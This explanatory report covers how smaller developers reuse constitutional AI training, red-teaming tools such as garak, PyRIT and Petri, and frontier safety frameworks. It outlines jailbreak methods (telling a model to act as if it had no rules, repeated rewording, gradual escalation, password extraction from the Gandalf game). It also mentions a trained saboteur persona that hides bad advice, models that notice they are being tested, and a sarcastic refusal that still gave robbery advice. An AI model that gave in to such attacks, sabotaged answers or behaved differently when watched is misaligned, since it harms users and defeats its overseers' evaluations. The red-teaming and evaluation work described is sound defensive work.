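Anyone who copies the recipe gets the method, the principles and a public collection of example prompts. Anthropic also released many of the harmful questions that people had written for its experiments, in the same dataset that Meta and Google used for their classifiers. Bai and colleagues also warn that when they trained a model for too long, it became harsh with users or padded its answers with phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When the judging model reasoned before choosing, it became overconfident, and keeping its probabilities between 40% and 60% improved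 the results.

A developer that copies the recipe does not get the judging model or the experience of the people who ran the experiments, and has to arrange its own tests. Bai and colleagues collected more than 18,000 comparisons from crowdworkers to evaluate 24 versions of their models, and few outside developers could afford a similar evaluation.

### Reproductions in small models

Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) describes a public reproduction using Mistral 7B, a model about a seventh the size of Anthropic's. The team used Anthropic's principles and about 42,600 of its prompts, with half going to each stage. They wrote their own sample critiques because Anthropic's were written for a very different model.

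They also simplified the second stage by treating every revised answer as better than the original, instead of having a model choose between two answers. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate preference model.

The finished model avoided harmful answers to all ten test prompts, while a model without the constitutional training did so for five. When the testers added a well-known trick, telling the model to act as if it had no rules, the scores fell to five and one respectively. The training did not seem to make the model less helpful. But the test used only ten prompts, all from the same collection as the training prompts. The results show that the recipe had an effect, but they are very weak evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar attack.

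Hugging Face published its code and data, which made the next attempt much easier. In *Training a Constitutional AI model using Hugging Face*, Moodley and Kapros (2025) describe training models on alternative constitutions for a course project, which took them a month at four or five hours a week. *contextual constitutional ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another project that used 3,000 of Hugging Face's prompts for each stage, which Hugging Face had taken from Anthropic.

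Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, had more trouble training Llama 3 8B on 10,000 revised answers and 5,000 pairs of answers, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick the better answer in each pair. The share of harmful prompts that succeeded fell substantially, from 71% to 42%, but remained high. The model's average score for helpfulness in conversation fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of the loss came in its second reply, where the score dropped by a full point.

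The model had also started ending its answers with long strings of repeated farewells. Zhang traced this to the first stage, where the model had learned to repeat itself from revised answers, many of which contained repeated emojis. Zhang suggests that only larger models may be able to improve themselves in this way.

The evidence for that is thin, because Zhang trained no larger model for comparison and Hugging Face reported no such collapse in a model of similar size. The mix of training data may be a better explanation. Bai and colleagues combined the revisions with ordinary helpful answers, as did Hugging Face, which warned that the revisions could otherwise damage the model. Zhang describes fine-tuning on the revisions alone. Developers copying the method can easily miss this detail, since it takes up only a few lines in Bai and colleagues' paper.

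Zhang later tried to fix the problem in an undated course project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, by using the cheaper GPT-4o-mini to remove repeated sentences and emojis from the data before each training stage. Training then ran smoothly, but Zhang had not yet tested the finished model for harmful answers, helpfulness or repetition, so it is unclear whether the farewells have gone.

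Some small models are also poor critics. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Menke and Tan tested self-criticism on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that no longer refused harmful requests. The models based on Llama produced much less harmful content after criticising their own answers, but the others had trouble recognising harm. Bai and colleagues had already found that models get better at identifying harm as they become more capable. A developer with a small model may therefore need to use another developer's larger model as well as the recipe.

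### Borrowing the judge

Researchers outside the laboratories that wrote constitution-style training recipes now use them routinely. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a recipe close to an open version of deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of teaching a model to reason about its safety policies. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b answers questions with a constitution in its context and an instruction to consider the rules while reasoning. The researchers keep only the answers and reasoning consistent with the constitution, then train on these examples with the constitution removed, so that the model has to learn the rules instead of looking them up.

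Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the questions, and its Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers during reinforcement learning. A company might not be allowed to do the same, because commercial providers have generally barred customers from using their models' output to train competing models.

An open-weight teacher avoids most of this problem. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used GLM 4.5 Air, a Chinese open-weight model, to train three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. One of the researchers works at Anthropic, so this was not entirely an outside effort. The team adapted the recipe to give a model a character described in about ten first-person statements. The list for a humorous assistant, for example, includes a willingness to tease users gently.

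The teacher answers questions with the list provided, and DPO trains the smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then writes 10,000 descriptions of itself and holds 2,000 conversations with itself, and trains on those too. This last step made the models better at staying in character. The researchers tested this by starting a conversation with a bland answer from the original model and asking the trained one to continue. A classifier identifying the intended character scored 0.95 out of 1 for Llama, compared with 0.79 without the last step.

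These tests measured whether a model stayed in character, not whether it was safe. One of the 11 characters was a saboteur that hides bad advice in apparently helpful answers, and the training shifted the models towards that character too. Bai and colleagues had warned that their method would also make it easier to train harmful systems.

Maiya and colleagues concluded that training the benign characters had little or no effect on general ability. That is mostly right, but Qwen's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 54.7% to 47.9% when it was trained on the character designed to put humanity's flourishing first. A developer copying the recipe would want to check for such losses before using the trained model.

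### Permission to reuse the text

Anthropic released *Claude's Constitution* (2026) under a Creative Commons CC0 dedication, which gives up copyright as far as the law allows. A competitor can copy the document, change it and train a commercial model on it without crediting Anthropic. OpenAI also used CC0 for the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

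Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recalls that a user persuaded Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a version of the document before Anthropic published it. Willison puts the published version at more than 35,000 tokens, which makes it much harder to use than the short principles of 2022. Using a small model to check routine answers against the full text would be impractical.

*Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes one way around this. The researchers used the full document to draft and score stories, but showed a model only the relevant section, out of 39, when it wrote an answer. Claude Opus 5 generated, rewrote and scored the material. For comparison, they also built training data from an invented handbook on careful work, which had a similar structure but no ethical content.

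That is a clear case of researchers reusing Anthropic's text. Companies that have trained commercial models on it are harder to find. One reason may be that the published instructions are incomplete. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the document to create training data and rank answers, but Maiya and colleagues point out that the leading laboratories have not disclosed their full methods for training a model's character. A smaller developer can now copy a much richer constitution than it could in 2022, but it has to work out more of the training method itself.

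### Whose values come with it

A developer who copies a constitution also copies its authors' judgements. Hugging Face's version of Anthropic's early principles has the model check whether an answer is inappropriate for young children. If a veterinary company trained its assistant on that principle, the assistant might avoid discussing putting a dog down, which pet owners need to ask about.

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) argue in *Living constitutions* that if a country builds its own model without deciding on its values, it will at best end up with those of the frontier laboratories. They would prefer Denmark to start from sources such as its own laws, professional ethics and a survey of 300,000 Danes, who ranked the welfare society, freedom and trust among their most important values.

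Beltoft and colleagues think that Anthropic's text has become harder to adapt. The 2023 version was a list of short rules drawn from sources including the UN's declaration of human rights, Apple's terms of service and Google DeepMind's rules, so another developer could choose which ones to use. In the 2026 version, broad values depend on one another, and the arguments are addressed to Claude. Beltoft and colleagues say that anyone adapting it must adopt large parts unchanged or revise it heavily.

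Developers can easily rewrite the principles. Bai and colleagues described their own choice of principles as fairly ad hoc, and thought that developers should adapt them to a model's use and location. *C3AI* (2025) reports building an effective constitution from 15 of 58 candidate principles, so a developer may not need a long list. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, says in its announcement that it worked with Anthropic to train a model on principles that members of the public helped write. *Multilingual Constitutional AI* adapted the method to harms that vary between cultures. The team claims 50% more harmless answers from a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, and has released 80,000 training examples in eight languages.

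Rewriting a constitution's principles takes little work but can have unexpected effects. Hugging Face rewrote two of Anthropic's principles to make a model refuse harmful requests with sarcasm. In one of the resulting examples, a user asks whether morning or night is better for robbing a convenience store. The answer mocks the idea, then recommends night because fewer people are around. The rewritten principles changed the tone of the answer but failed to keep out the harmful advice.

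Rewriting the text also does not change the AI judge's values. If GPT-4o picks which of two answers better respects Danish ideas of equality, its choice depends partly on what it has learned about equality. A Danish team could check this by asking Danes to judge a few hundred of the same pairs, which would cost less than replacing the AI judge entirely and would show where the judge goes wrong.

Beltoft and colleagues propose that a constitution should record lasting disagreements by including minority wordings beside the main one. In their simulation, the process held up when half the participating citizens were trying to sabotage it, provided at least three quarters of the deciding committee acted in good faith. They have not trained a model this way. A developer would still have to decide what the model should do when the main wording and a minority wording conflict.

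### Changing the values of a large model

Thomson Reuters, the news and legal information company, has tried this on a much larger scale. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models for professional work, partly to align them with custom constitutions instead of accepting the values they came with. A joint laboratory with Imperial College London produced realigned versions called Snowdon, and the finished Thomson models had further training.

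The company ran its own tests, with scores out of 100.

| Model | Political neutrality | Robustness | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B (original) | 51.5 | 66.7 | 95.9 |
| Snowdon-1.0-Large (realigned) | 85.3 | 42.2 | 78.8 |
| Thomson-1.0-Large (finished) | 97.3 | 60.3 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B (original) | 78.5 | 48.7 | 89.2 |
| Snowdon-1.1-Small (realigned) | 91.5 | 47.3 | 87.7 |
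| Thomson-1.0-Small (finished) | 98.5 | 56.3 | 89.1 |

Realignment made both models more politically neutral by this measure, so a developer can change some of the values it inherits. But the large model became much less resistant to attacks, scoring 17 points lower in adversarial testing. The finished version recovered most of those points. Its later training included safety data from NVIDIA, but too much else changed at the same time to tell from the figures how much that data helped.

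The project needed up to three dozen engineers and scientists and up to 368 NVIDIA B200 processors. Chen and colleagues put the final training run for the large model at under $450,000, but total development at about $40 million, mostly for research and infrastructure that the company can reuse. Changing the models' values was only part of this work, so a narrower project would cost less. Public funding is another option. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a Swiss open model with its own charter, credits a grant from the national supercomputing centre.

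## Red-teaming tools and how smaller developers use them

Thomson Reuters attacked its realigned model and counted the failures, which showed how much the model had weakened. Smaller developers can run similar tests with free software from NVIDIA, Microsoft and Anthropic, but they still have to check whether the scores are right.

### How an automated test works

Most automated red-teaming tools follow the same design. A program or a second model converses with the model under test, based on a set of scenarios. A judge, which may be a keyword list, a classifier or another language model, scores the answers, and the software compiles the scores into a report.

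The simplest tests send prepared prompts one at a time, while others adapt to the model's answers. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, which explains how Anthropic's tool Petri works, gives an example in which an "auditor" model plays a user who is entering a manic episode without realising it. The user wants to empty their savings account that night and drive to Nevada. If the model under test urges caution, the auditor can rewind the conversation, leave out the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. The tested model does not remember the first attempt, so the auditor can compare its reactions to the two versions. A third model then reads the transcript, scores it from 1 to 10 for faults such as flattery, and explains the scores in writing by referring to particular messages.

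The judge also scores the test itself, including how realistic the scenario was and whether the conversation got stuck in a loop. Meridian Labs advises users to check these scores first. A good result for the model does not count as a pass if the conversation made no progress.

### garak, PyRIT and Petri compared

NVIDIA's garak works like a network scanner (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, *garak*, 2024). Each of its "probes" may send a model thousands of prompts to try to bring out one kind of failure, such as recommending software packages that do not exist. Some of its "detectors" are trained classifiers. Others look for keywords in the answers, so they catch only the failure they were written for. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) counts 33 categories of probe and notes that garak's summary page does not show individual failures. Garak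 saves the model's answers in a separate file, which somebody has to read to find those failures.

Microsoft's PyRIT is a set of components that a tester combines into an attack. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, describe components that supply prompts, rewrite them, send them to a model, store the conversations and score the answers. Microsoft's own specialists had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations. In one demonstration, it used GPT-4o to attack Gandalf, a chatbot game that guards a password with stronger defences at each of ten levels. PyRIT obtained the passwords for the first four levels, but the team had to write a connection and a scoring method for the game, and a company without a programmer would struggle to use the tool.

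Petri tests for broader tendencies, such as deception. Its scenarios are instructions in plain English, so someone who doesn't program, such as a vet, could write one. Making the test convincing is harder. Anthropic warns that a model can often detect that it is being tested, and the tester then no longer sees how it normally behaves. An add-on called Dish reduces this problem by running the model with the instructions and software it would have in a real product. According to its page on PyPI, a site for Python software, Dish does this inside an isolated environment, which takes an engineer to set up.

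| Tool | What it tests | How it scores | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Many known weaknesses, mostly with prepared prompts | Keywords and trained classifiers | Running a command and reading the saved answers |
| PyRIT | Whatever the tester sets up, including images and audio | Rules, a classifier or a language model | Programming and some knowledge of attacks |
| Petri | Tendencies that may appear only in long conversations | A language model gives scores and reasons | Writing scenarios and judging whether they were realistic |

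Long conversations are also expensive. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes 1,500 Petri audits of up to 30 turns for each strategy it compares, which means up to 45,000 answers from the tested models, plus the auditor's messages and the judge's reading. When the researchers limited conversations to two or ten turns, they no longer saw the effect they had found in longer ones. A small company that saves money by keeping its tests short could miss similar problems.

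### Who runs the tools

Garak is an NVIDIA project and PyRIT is a Microsoft one. Petri was Anthropic's, but *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in May that Anthropic had passed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that makes tools for evaluating AI. Anthropic wanted people to see Petri's results as neutral, which is difficult when one of the companies under test owns the tool.

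Promptfoo, another popular tool, began instead as an independent start-up in 2024, and its project page now describes it as part of OpenAI. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep it open source and to continue supporting other companies' models. OpenAI plans to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that use AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to keep improving the tool.

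A smaller developer that uses Promptfoo now depends on a competitor, OpenAI, for new tests. But the code is public, so the developer can check whether the tests favour OpenAI's models, and the licence lets anyone continue developing the existing version if OpenAI stops maintaining it.

### What smaller developers have run

The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI used Promptfoo in 2025, before OpenAI bought the tool. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* compares Moonshot's trillion-parameter open-weight model with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Promptfoo generated three English prompts for each combination of topic and attack method, plus three in Chinese where the combination allowed it. People then reviewed the results. The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers to requests about crime.

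| Attack method | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 100 | 99.6 | 95.5 | 99.2 |
| Repeated automatic rewording | 57.6 | 21.2 | 25.8 | 53.0 |
| Gradual escalation over a conversation | 56.1 | 31.8 | 42.4 | 59.1 |

Kimi K2 handled every plain request acceptably but failed more than 40% of the time against each of the two harder methods, so a developer that tested only plain requests would have missed these failures.

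The number of tests was also small, at 66 per method (six prompts on each of eleven crime topics), and the percentages for the two harder methods are consistent with that total. Kimi K2 therefore passed 38 of the rewording tests and Qwen3 passed 35, too close to rank them. DeepSeek-V3 passed only 14, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

Moonshot also warns that an attack can lose its original meaning after several rounds of rewriting, so a model may pass some tests without having resisted the original attack.

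A different test produced nearly the opposite ranking. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports that Holistic AI, a company that sells AI testing, scored Kimi K2 at 42% and DeepSeek at 87% for resisting attacks. The two tests used different prompts and perhaps different versions of the models, so neither result disproves the other. A customer choosing between the two models could reach either conclusion, depending on which test they read.

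Other developers assemble their own tests. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model, describes 224 Korean prompts written by the developer's staff or collected at an internal red-teaming event. Most were conversations that built up to a harmful request. Attacks succeeded 12.1% of the time when the model answered directly and 33.9% when it reasoned first. Against Alibaba's Qwen3.5, they succeeded between 21% and 22% of the time in both modes.

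The Korean team wrote its own attacks but used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge, so any mistakes GPT-5 made in assessing Korean conversations affect all these figures. *K2-V2* (2025), a paper on an open model unrelated to Moonshot's, describes the cheaper approach of taking about 200 prompts from each of 72 existing safety datasets. The model gave safe answers more than 95% of the time in most categories.

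Technical reports probably understate how widely people use these tools, because most companies that deploy a model never publish a report. Webster and D'Angelo say that more than 350,000 developers have used Promptfoo and that 130,000 use it each month. They were counting users of their own product, and Promptfoo also runs ordinary quality tests, so the number who use it for red-teaming must be lower.

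### Reading a failure rate

If the veterinary company runs 1,000 tests on its assistant and the judge flags 20 answers as failures, the measured failure rate is 2%. If the tests were a random sample of everything users might try, the true rate would probably lie between about 1.3% and 3.1%.

But the 2% failure rate depends on which tests were chosen. If none of them concerns medicine for cats, the rate gives no information about overdoses. If 50 of them concern medicine and all 20 failures are among those, the assistant fails 40% of the medical tests and none of the others. The company needs to look at the results by topic before relying on the average.

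The judge can also be wrong. If it catches only half of the real failures and never flags a good answer, the 20 flags imply 40 failures, and the true rate is about 4%. More generally, with F real failures among 1,000 answers, the expected number of flags is:

recall × F + false positive rate × (1,000 − F)

With a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 1%, 20 flags imply about 20 real failures. The true failure rate is then about 2%, the same as the flagged rate, but only because the roughly ten harmless answers that were flagged happen to offset the ten real failures that were missed. The company could spend a week fixing the harmless answers.

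A vet could check the judge by reading the 20 flagged answers and a random 200 of the 980 that passed. If all the flags are correct and four of the 200 are bad, the judge has missed about 20 failures in total, and the true rate is again about 4%. This estimate is useful but rough, because it is based on only four failures. The judge might have missed as few as five or as many as 50.

The veterinary company may find this kind of checking easier than large laboratories would, because its customers are specialists in the answers it needs to check. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), which used garak's detectors to judge some of its attacks, acknowledges that human judges would have been preferable but that some of the answers required specialist knowledge.

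Someone determined to misuse the assistant can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 64%. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), on Microsoft's experience, recommends automation partly because models do not always give the same answer to the same prompt, and automation lets testers estimate how often a failure occurs.

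### When everyone uses the same tests

Shared tests save each small developer from writing its own. They also let developers compare how models perform on the same prompts, provided the same judge scores them. The K2-V2 team could show an improvement over its previous model because it tested both in the same way.

However, developers can train their models on public tests. Derczynski and colleagues trained a small model to provoke toxic answers, using the Anthropic conversations that Meta and Google used for their classifiers. They warn that this data has become stale because many developers have already used it to teach their models what not to say. For example, a hypothetical model might fail 20 of 1,000 public prompts and 20 of 1,000 new ones. After training on the public prompts, it might fail only two of those but still fail 18 of the new ones. Its public score would suggest that failures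 had fallen by 90%, when they had fallen by only 10% on new prompts.

Training on the tests can be legitimate, because developers test models to find and repair faults, and attackers can read the public prompts too. But a developer misleads people if it presents the new score as evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar attack.

Derczynski and colleagues call it "pointless" to treat garak's results as a benchmark, because users configure each run differently and an answer that is harmful in one product may be fine in another. This is a good reason not to rank companies by their garak scores. The objection is weaker when one company compares two versions of its own assistant with the same settings, which would be a sensible way to check whether fine-tuning had made the assistant less safe.

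A developer can keep a fixed set of public tests for comparison and add new ones that it has never trained on. A much higher score on the public tests would suggest that the model had learned them. Petri can help produce the new tests. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) instructed Petri's auditor to invent a scenario each time instead of reusing a known one. But two models may then face tests of different difficulty. In *Petri Bloom*, the guide to a related tool that generates whole sets of tests, Meridian Labs asks users to publish their full starting configuration with their results.

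Testing a model against a fixed list also reveals little about how it would fare against an attacker that learns. OpenAI trained a model to attack other models, and *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that it succeeded substantially more often than human red-teamers. A model that passes every public test could still do badly against such an attacker.

### Mozilla's contribution to garak's users

One source of new tests is 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security team, which pays researchers for discovering new ways to manipulate AI systems. The team built a scanner on top of garak, adding a graphical interface, scheduled tests and comparisons between models. In *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, Mozilla announced the scanner's release under Apache 2.0 with 179 community probes, plus six based on techniques that researchers had reported for payment.

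Garak's licence did not require any of this, and Mozilla could have kept its scanner private. Instead, it gave other garak users, including NVIDIA, new tests and an easier way to run them, neither of which garak's original maker had.

Only Mozilla's paid edition includes its nearly 500 probes for techniques that are not yet public. Mozilla has good reasons to delay releasing them, since publishing an attack before anyone has fixed the weakness would help attackers, and tests go stale more slowly when they are secret. Mozilla says it will keep adding probes to the free version as it discloses new techniques. But a ten-person company that cannot afford the paid edition will get those tests later than richer companies, and perhaps after some attackers have learned the techniques.

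## Safety frameworks written from other companies' templates

A developer that knows a model's failure rate still has to decide whether to release the model. In a safety framework, the developer decides in advance which test results would lead it to withhold the model or strengthen its safeguards. Several smaller developers have published frameworks much like those of the frontier laboratories.

### The parts of a framework

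*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) notes that safety frameworks usually concern catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons. A full framework has six parts, which the table fills in for a hypothetical start-up that trains coding models.

Its threshold comes from the policy of Magic, a real start-up of that kind. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes the policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

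| Part | The start-up's version |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Helping criminals break into computer systems |
| Threshold | The model cuts an expert's cost of finding "zero-days" (flaws unknown to the software's maker) at least tenfold |
| Test | Experts look for flaws in practice software, some with the model and some without |
| Safeguard | The company checks customers' identities, screens their requests and guards the weights against theft |
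| Decision rule | No release until the safeguards work, and no training of stronger models until the weights are secure |
| Reporting duty | The company publishes the test results within two weeks of release |

Suppose experts without the model spend $50,000 worth of time on each flaw they find, and those with it spend $7,000. The model has cut the cost about sevenfold, which is under the threshold, so the start-up can release it. An engineer then spends two weeks connecting the model to debugging software and letting it retry failed attempts. The cost per flaw falls to $4,000, a 12.5-fold reduction from the original $50,000, and the model is now over the threshold although nobody has retrained it.

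Criminals could do the same engineering, so the start-up should rely on the second result. Developers call this engineering elicitation. METR found that seven of 12 published policies committed to it, and Magic's was not among those seven.

These safeguards would be little use to an open-weight developer, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the checks and filters, and the weights are already public. Once a model reached the threshold, the developer would have to keep the weights private or show that it had removed the dangerous knowledge in training. A developer that copies a closed developer's framework therefore has to rewrite the safeguards that provide most of the protection.

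### How the form spread

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. OpenAI followed later that year with its Preparedness Framework. As METR quotes it, OpenAI could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower.

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), published that August, compared only three frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The December 2025 edition covers 12. The additions include frameworks from Magic, Cohere of Canada, the South Korean internet company NAVER and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42.

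METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not yet published a framework: Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. All six are much smaller than the frontier laboratories, so a promise to publish and a few existing frameworks to copy were not enough to get every smaller developer to publish one.

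METR also writes templates. It released its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) under the copyright waiver that Anthropic later used for Claude's constitution, and it offered an earlier version in English, French and Chinese. A developer that starts from one of these templates deprives Anthropic and OpenAI of nothing. Anthropic even wants others to copy its approach, since it says that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". The complaint of exploitation is therefore weaker for templates than for any other kind of tool.

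Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a Chinese template, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, in July 2025. It divides risk into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can release a model in the green zone with ordinary monitoring, needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release in the yellow zone, and must suspend development or deployment in the red zone. The framework includes all six parts in some form, but sets two thresholds for each danger instead of one.

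### Two frameworks beside Google DeepMind's

METR's latest comparison checks each policy for nine elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. G42's has all nine, like those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Amazon's has eight, NAVER's five and Cohere's four. The count measures only what companies have written down, so it doesn't show that G42 is better than Amazon at testing models. G42 also had expert help writing its policy from METR itself and SaferAI, another non-profit.

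The next table compares NAVER's and G42's frameworks with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The entries for NAVER come from NAVER (2024), and those for G42 come from METR's quotations, G42's summary and a report by the newspaper Aletihad.

| Clause | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | NAVER, August 2024 | G42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI research | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons | Biological threats, offensive cybersecurity |
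| Cyber threshold | An amateur could carry out severe attacks, or the model could attack poorly defended organisations by itself | None | The model automates powerful attacks that could cause critical damage |
| When to test | After every sixfold rise in effective computing, and every three months of fine-tuning | Every three months, or when performance rises sixfold | Throughout the model's life |
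| Safeguards | Four levels for deployment, five for security | A grid of four cases | Four levels for each |
| If a model is too risky | Pause, or take further precautions | Withhold it | Add safeguards, change the system or limit its deployment |
| Outside checks | Still exploring them | Work with universities and users | Annual external reviews |

NAVER published its page less than three months after Google DeepMind's, and both pages contain the same two numbers. Neither company says that NAVER borrowed them, but it probably did, because six is not an obvious choice.

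If NAVER did borrow the sixfold figure, it left out effective compute, the measure that made the figure usable. A developer can estimate effective compute from the size of a training run and the efficiency of its methods, but it is unclear what a sixfold rise in performance would be. A model that scores 30% on a test, for example, cannot go on to score 180%. NAVER suggests using the amount of compute as an indicator, which helps, but it gives no rule for converting between compute and performance.

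Google DeepMind also chose its interval to work with a set of early warning tests. It planned to make these strict enough that a model would fail them before it became dangerous, with enough margin to last until the next round of testing. NAVER adopted a three-month interval without publishing such tests, so readers cannot tell whether that is too long.

G42's levels are closer to Google DeepMind's original. The lowest security level is better suited to G42's own work because it allows open-source release of models with no significant security risks, which Google DeepMind's version has no equivalent for. G42 is less careful at the highest level. Google DeepMind admits that preventing all access to a dangerous capability is an open research problem, while G42 promises "maximum safety protocols" in its summary without acknowledging that the problem is unsolved.

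### What a copied threshold needs

Most of the cost of a safety framework comes after it is written. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers some way behind the leading companies, describes what it takes to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Testers have to try as hard to draw out the ability as a criminal with the weights would. They might fine-tune the model to attempt harmful tasks, connect it to tools or have several copies work together. For biological weapons, METR suggests giving people without specialist training safe laboratory tasks and comparing how well they do with and without the model. A start-up of 20 programmers could easily copy this test into its own framework, but it would need a laboratory, volunteers and a biologist to run it.

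A capability threshold can do harm if a company has no testers to check whether its model crosses it. The company can truthfully announce that its model has not been shown to cross any threshold, and customers may take this as evidence that the model is safe, even though nobody has tested it.

Thresholds based on public tests are cheaper because developers can check them without hiring experts. xAI, for example, will deploy a model only if its rate of dishonest answers is below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Any developer could borrow that rule, but it is very lenient, since a model could lie almost half the time and pass.

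A smaller developer can also base its framework on the dangers it can test for. Cohere sells models to businesses, and its framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. The framework scores poorly on METR's list because it has no catastrophic thresholds. But a company of Cohere's size can measure how often its model writes insecure code, which would harm its customers. Measuring this seems a better use of a small safety team than setting a pandemic threshold it cannot test, provided the company's models are too weak to help cause a pandemic.

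The best defence of templates is that they give newcomers a place to start. METR's pre-frontier version requires little at first. A developer may go ahead if its model scores below chosen limits on general tests, scores below further limits on cheap tests of dangerous knowledge, and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. Once any of these conditions fails, the developer must begin the expensive tests and halt if safeguards are not ready. Because it learns of these later requirements early, it has time to hire the people it will need.

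There are signs that publishing a framework can lead a company to add safety staff. G42 set out a three-phase plan, with governance and basic security in the first six months and red-teaming in the next six. NAVER created a dedicated AI Safety Center in March 2026, nearly two years after its first framework. Neither fact proves that the framework was the cause, but employees can cite a published promise when they ask for a budget.

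The template's sample limits are out of date, however. They describe the best models of early 2024, and the template lists GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among its reference models. A good open-weight model of 2026 would exceed these limits at once, so its developer would never get the less demanding period below them. METR expects developers to choose their own limits, but a developer that keeps raising them to match the current best models can stay "behind the frontier" indefinitely while its models become far more capable than those that worried people in 2024. The limits for dangerous knowledge should stay where they are unless there is new evidence about the danger.

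The template's structure is useful even where its content is irrelevant. The veterinary company's two-page version does not need to mention weapons. The dangerous capability it covers is recommending a harmful dose, and the threshold might be one such answer in 500. A vet tests the assistant every month, the software checks doses against a table of maximums as a safeguard, and a named person has the authority to switch the assistant off. The company also promises to tell the clinics if it finds a serious error, and its existing staff can do all of this.

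### How the law treats borrowing

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. None of these laws prohibits copying a framework's text. They differ on who must have a framework, and European rules also cover when a developer may rely on another party's tests.

The European Commission's Code of Practice is a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* asks developers to justify when they will test, what level of risk they will accept and who is responsible. They also have to estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next risk level.

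Ordinarily, independent outsiders must evaluate the model too. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if it cannot find a qualified evaluator, or if it uses test scores and features such as the model's architecture to show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that developers of similarly safe models need not publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports.

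*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the Code, describes this clause as quite broad. It is much broader for a company reusing its own work than for one borrowing from a rival, because developers usually have the necessary information only about their own models. Mistral, for example, could not easily show that a new model resembles the latest Claude, because Anthropic keeps Claude's architecture secret.

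An open-weight reference model would be easier to use, since anyone can inspect it and run the same tests on it and on their own model. If the clause works this way, an open-weight developer that puts a model through the full process could spare smaller developers some of the work. This is a sensible compromise between accepting another developer's safety findings outright and rejecting them. A developer may rely on another's conclusion if it can show that the two models are alike, which takes some testing of its own. METR's template has a looser rule, which sometimes lets a developer rule out a danger by comparing its model's general abilities with those of a model that others have tested.

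The Code says that simplified ways of complying, such as exemption from some reporting, should be possible for small firms where proportionate. It does not exempt them from assessing the risks.

Most will never need the relief, because this part of the Code applies only to models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token of text. A model with 30 billion parameters, the size of Muse Glimmer, would reach the line after about 56 trillion tokens:

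6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (56 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵

The experts who led the drafting assumed that only five to 15 companies would fall under these rules. They also warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise the threshold or add other criteria. Otherwise, smaller developers with no especially dangerous models would have to write full frameworks, and many would presumably copy them from other companies.

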